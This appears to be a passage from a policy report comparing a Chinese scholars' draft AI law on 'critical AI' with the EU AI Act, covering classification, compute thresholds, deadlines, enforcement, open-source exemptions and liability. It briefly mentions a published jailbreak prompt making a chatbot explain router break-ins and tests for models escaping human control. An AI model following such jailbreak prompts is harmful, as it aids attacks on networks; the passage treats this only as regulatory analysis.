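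The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, where drafter Cheng Ying works, wrote in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on AI safety governance") that AI safety is harder to test than traditional cybersecurity and data security, and that traditional management methods are poorly suited to it.

The critical AI duties in Articles 51 to 57 do not name any tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape human control. They also do not specify what test result should stop a launch. A regulator could still demand such tests, since the assessment in Article 42 covers security risks and effects on the public interest. National standards under Article 62 could also include them, and Article 77 would separately require safety assessments of general AI.

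Chinese industry has moved further on this point since the draft appeared. The technology news site IT之家 (2025) reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* that the academy and other institutions presented a new set of AI safety commitments in July 2025, which added a commitment to prevent risks from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. A law based on the scholars' draft would need a similar provision if its foundation-model category is to address more than ordinary security.

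### A chatbot provider's first year

A company that has trained its own model and sells a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people would already have to deal with regulators. Wang and colleagues note that providers of certain generative AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering them in China. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A panorama of China's AI regulations"; Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), also from Han Kun, explains that the rules on synthetic media, which cover generated text, require filing from services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people. The drafters do not specify whether registration as critical AI would replace any of these requirements.

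At the start of the year, the company is notified that the model behind the chatbot is critical AI. It has 7 working days to register on a national AI supervision platform. If the other duties already applied before designation, the company should have a security body, a person in charge and an emergency plan in place. If Wang and colleagues are right that these duties begin only with designation, the company has to create all three now, because the draft provides no transition period. The authority then takes up to six working weeks to respond, and the chatbot stays on sale during that time.

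In the third month, a fault shows some users other people's conversations. The infrastructure rules are meant for incidents like this. The company activates its emergency plan, takes part of the service offline, informs users and the authority, fixes the fault, and restores the service.

A month later, a blogger publishes a prompt that makes the chatbot explain how to break into a common type of router. The company has to decide whether this is an incident, even though nothing has malfunctioned in the usual sense. Without a definition of "incident", a cautious company would report it, and the authority might soon receive more such reports than it could read.

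If a company replaces a model already determined to be critical AI with a much stronger one, Article 42 requires a new risk assessment, but it is unclear whether the old determination covers the new model. Under the infrastructure regulations, an operator has to report major changes that may affect its status, and the authorities then have three months to decide again. The scholars' draft has no such procedure, so a company would also have no easy way to lose the label, even if most of its users left.

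In the autumn, inspectors test the chatbot without a specific suspicion, and the company joins an emergency drill. It also buys a smaller rival and merges the two businesses, and it must report the merger under Article 57.

A company must also complete an assessment each year, but the deadline is unclear. "Each year" in Article 54 could mean each calendar year or each twelve months after the notice. If it means each calendar year, a company that received its notice in November might have only a few weeks to complete its first assessment.

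## Comparison with the EU's high-risk and general-purpose categories

The EU's AI Act covers most of the systems that the scholars' draft would classify as critical AI, but it divides them between two regimes. AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or triage, falls under the rules for high-risk systems. The largest language models fall under separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Each regime has its own duties and starting dates, whereas the draft would give the makers of a grid controller and a very large language model the same list of duties.

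### High-risk systems

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use.

The product rule applies to AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI is high-risk only if the relevant law also requires an outside body to check the product.

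The other rule depends on a list of uses. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* reproduces the list, which covers eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A company can conclude that its listed system is not high-risk if the system does only a minor task, such as sorting files before a person decides. The company has to record its reasons and register the system, and it cannot use this exception for a system that profiles people.

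In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the digital omnibus on AI. One amendment narrows the term "safety component". AI that only helps users, improves performance or makes a service more efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The scholars' draft has no such limit. A tool that summarises maintenance notes for a power company would be critical AI on a literal reading of the draft's Article 50, but it would not be high-risk in the EU.

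### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model is roughly what the draft calls a foundation model, but the EU uses a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations).

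Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time or from others with an equivalent impact. Under the current text of *Article 51*, a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

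A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold.

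The threshold is partly a political compromise. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that it was a middle ground between the 10^24 that the European Parliament wanted and the 10^26 that the Commission wanted. The Commission can change it and says on its website that the threshold is under review.

Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* lists the criteria the Commission uses when it designates a model itself. They include parameters, compute, and the numbers of business customers and other users, which cover all three of the draft's measures for foundation models. The EU has the advantage of having published a numerical threshold for one of these measures, which settles most cases without weighing the others.

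### Dates and enforcement

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026 the duties for large models are therefore binding, but the main duties for high-risk systems are not. According to the omnibus, they were delayed because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would apply them. The delay had wide support. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45.

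Systems already on the market get even more time. If a company starts selling a hiring filter in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes that design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.

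The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are much more immediate. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. Its powers extend to companies based outside the EU, so a Chinese developer with European customers could have to follow these rules whether or not China adopts the draft.

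The draft's top fine, 5% of turnover, is a higher percentage, but Zhang and colleagues do not say whether this means worldwide turnover. A large fine also has little effect if the regulator lacks the staff to build a case. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

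### Importance or risk

The EU classifies AI systems as high-risk based on the harm they could do to health, safety or fundamental rights, so economic importance alone is not enough. The port scheduling system that could rank high under Article 61 of the scholars' draft would normally fall outside the EU's high-risk rules, because ports are not on the Annex III list and scheduling errors rarely injure anyone.

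The contrast is weaker for large models. A model's reach in the European market is one of the grounds for designating it, and Annex XIII presumes a high impact once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The EU's concern is still how far a fault would spread, which is not quite the same as the model's importance. In practice, though, Chinese and EU officials would both pay attention to a model that thousands of companies depend on.

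### Who classifies a system

In the EU, the company classifies its own product first. The maker of a hiring filter has to check Annex III. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the developer of a large model has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway.

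A developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the 10^25 threshold. It would have to show this from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months. The scholars' draft has no equivalent of either procedure.

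Under the draft, officials would identify critical AI, which would spare a small company the cost of a legal opinion. But they would have to find the systems themselves, and a developer training a very large model would have no duty to tell them it was nearing the threshold. The EU's method seems clearly better for large models, since the developer knows how much compute it is using and outsiders can only estimate. The case for the EU's method is less clear for high-risk systems, because a company has an obvious interest in deciding that its product does only a minor task.

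### Before launch

The maker of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act before selling it. The maker checks the system against the Act's requirements, prepares technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. Most high-risk systems must also be entered in a register. The scholars' draft would instead require a general risk assessment before launch and a filing after the notice of determination.

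Under the EU procedure, companies carry out the whole assessment themselves for most uses in Annex III. An outside body is involved mainly in biometrics and in products that already require outside assessment, such as many medical devices. A hiring company in Munich and one in Shanghai would therefore both assess their own filters before launch, but the Munich company would have to follow a much more detailed checklist and could not legally sell its filter without completing it.

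The EU does not require a conformity assessment for general-purpose models. A developer has to meet its duties and notify the Commission, but it does not need to wait for approval. In this respect, the EU treats its largest models much as the draft would treat critical AI.

### What the duties contain

The draft has counterparts to many of the EU's high-risk requirements, such as those on data quality, logs, human supervision and protection against attacks. The EU also imposes duties on organisations that use these systems. For example, a hospital would have to follow a triage tool's instructions for use and assign trained staff to oversee it. A public hospital would also have to assess the tool's effects on patients' fundamental rights. The draft's critical AI chapter gives users only one duty, which concerns procurement.

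The draft's organisational requirements are stricter than the EU's. The EU has no general rule that makers of high-risk systems must report mergers or join state emergency drills. It requires these makers to manage risks and monitor their products continuously, but it sets no fixed yearly assessment.

The biggest difference concerns large models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, such as explain how to break into a router. The draft's critical AI duties do not name any such test. Article 55 also requires providers to reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

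The EU adds detail through a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. The code's safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory has to examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Both texts also deal with companies that build on someone else's model. Since the omnibus, the EU can fine a model supplier that fails to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker of a high-risk system needs to comply. Article 90 of the draft by Zhang and colleagues would also require a contract, but one that covers permitted uses, how risks are handled and legal liability. A startup that builds a triage tool on a rented model would probably find the EU contract more useful, because it cannot test its tool properly without knowing the model's limitations.

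### Open-source models

The EU exempts open-source developers from preparing certain documents for a general-purpose model if its licence is free and open and they publish its parameters and architecture. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Chun and colleagues point out that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. An open-source system for a high-risk use also has to meet the high-risk rules.

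The draft would exclude free and open-source AI from the whole law, so the two texts differ most over the largest free models. The EU's position is easier to defend because a developer cannot recall a model's parameters after releasing them, so testing before release matters more than it does for a model on the developer's own servers.

In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* ("AI legislation: EU experience and a Chinese path", 2024), the legal scholars Xu Wei and Zhang Limei list free and open-source systems among the AI Act's exemptions but don't mention the exceptions to that exemption. This omission makes the EU's rules seem much closer to the draft than they are.

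### Liability

The EU has no special liability rule for high-risk AI. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Under the proposal, victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

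The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product even if customers use it online. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product whether or not the manufacturer was at fault. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the link or both, provided they are likely.

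In the EU, the woman in the earlier example, whose heart attack a triage tool missed, would not have to argue about the provider's care, and she might get help proving causation, which the scholars' draft does not offer. She could also sue the maker of a defective model inside the tool, whereas the draft's presumption of fault applies only to providers.

A rejected job applicant would be in a weaker position. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, but not a lost salary or discrimination on its own. The applicant would have to rely on national law or on equality law, which has its own rules on proof. Article 85 of the draft does not list types of damage, so its presumption of fault could help the applicant if the filter counted as critical AI.

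### The five test systems under EU rules

| System | Scholars' draft | EU AI Act | EU duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid controller | Critical | Probably high-risk | December 2027 |
| Hospital triage tool | Almost certainly critical | High-risk | December 2027 |
| Hiring filter | Unclear | High-risk | December 2027 |
| Paid chatbot with hundreds of millions of users | Probably critical, through its model | Model almost certainly has systemic risk | August 2025 |
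| Large model released free with open weights | Probably not critical | Systemic risk if above 10^25 | August 2025 |

The grid controller's status is less certain in the EU than in China. An explanatory recital in the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. A grid may well need its main controller to function, which would suggest that the controller is not a safety component. The omnibus suggests that it is one, because it includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, as a failure that caused a long blackout certainly would. A regulator would probably follow the newer text.

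Annex III names emergency patient triage and the filtering of job applications, so neither case needs much interpretation. The triage tool may also be a medical device, in which case its maker would follow the assessment procedure in medical device law, and the product rules, which start in August 2028, would also cover it. The December 2027 date would probably still apply, because Annex III lists triage.

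In the EU, the chatbot company has only light duties for the chatbot itself, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The heavier duties concern the model. If the company uses another firm's model, those duties normally fall on the supplier, and the supplier's reach across all its customers can count towards designation. The Chinese draft does not settle which firm would bear the duties in that case, or whether the supplier's total reach would count.

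### One class or two

A single class is easier to explain and administer because it would have one definition, one register and one list of duties. A company whose system was both a large model and a medical tool would not have to work out which rules applied to which part. China could also add a new type of critical AI without designing a new regime for it.

The EU's two regimes are harder to follow, partly because lawmakers did not plan them together. Chun and colleagues write that the Act began as product safety law and that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led to major changes, which produced a "parallel governance track" for general-purpose AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the basic division of supervision, in which the AI Office handles models and national authorities handle other systems. But under the omnibus,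 the AI Office supervises both the model and a hiring filter built on it if the same developer makes both, while a national authority supervises the filter if a small firm builds it on a rented model.

Xu and Zhang Limei say the EU's risk levels are too static. They want China to grade each use by factors such as the number of people it reaches, the maturity of the technology and the likelihood of accidents. Self-driving systems could then start as high-risk and move to a lower level as the technology and roads improved. This fits the draft well, since Article 61 would have the authorities keep adjusting their grading standards.

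The criticism is only partly fair, because the Commission can add or remove Annex III uses and change the compute threshold without a new law. Xu and Zhang Limei also complain that the EU's criteria are open to too many interpretations, but their own method would leave officials even more room to interpret.

They also argue that one law for finance, education, employment and communications cannot take proper account of the different risks in each, an objection that applies more strongly to the draft than to the EU. They mention that Ding Xiaodong, another Chinese legal scholar, would therefore start with laws for particular fields and uses, while Zhang Linghan prefers a unified law. They themselves propose a compromise, a general law with specific rules beneath it. Ding and Zhang disagree about how many statutes China needs, not how many classes a statute should have, but Ding's reasoning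 also supports separate duties for separate kinds of risk.

The best argument for two regimes is that the two kinds of system need different tests. A triage tool has one use, so its developer can test it on the patients it will serve. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use and has to look for dangerous abilities instead. A single list of duties for both will either be vague or include tests that make no sense for one of them, such as checking whether a power grid controller can help design a virus.

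The draft could still lead to a similar result, because Article 60 would let each oversight department write rules for its own field. The health authorities could require clinical tests for triage tools, and the financial authorities could regulate AI in banks. But a foundation model does not belong to any one field, so it would need separate rules, probably written through the coordinating mechanism in Article 58. China would then have two regimes for what the draft calls "critical AI".
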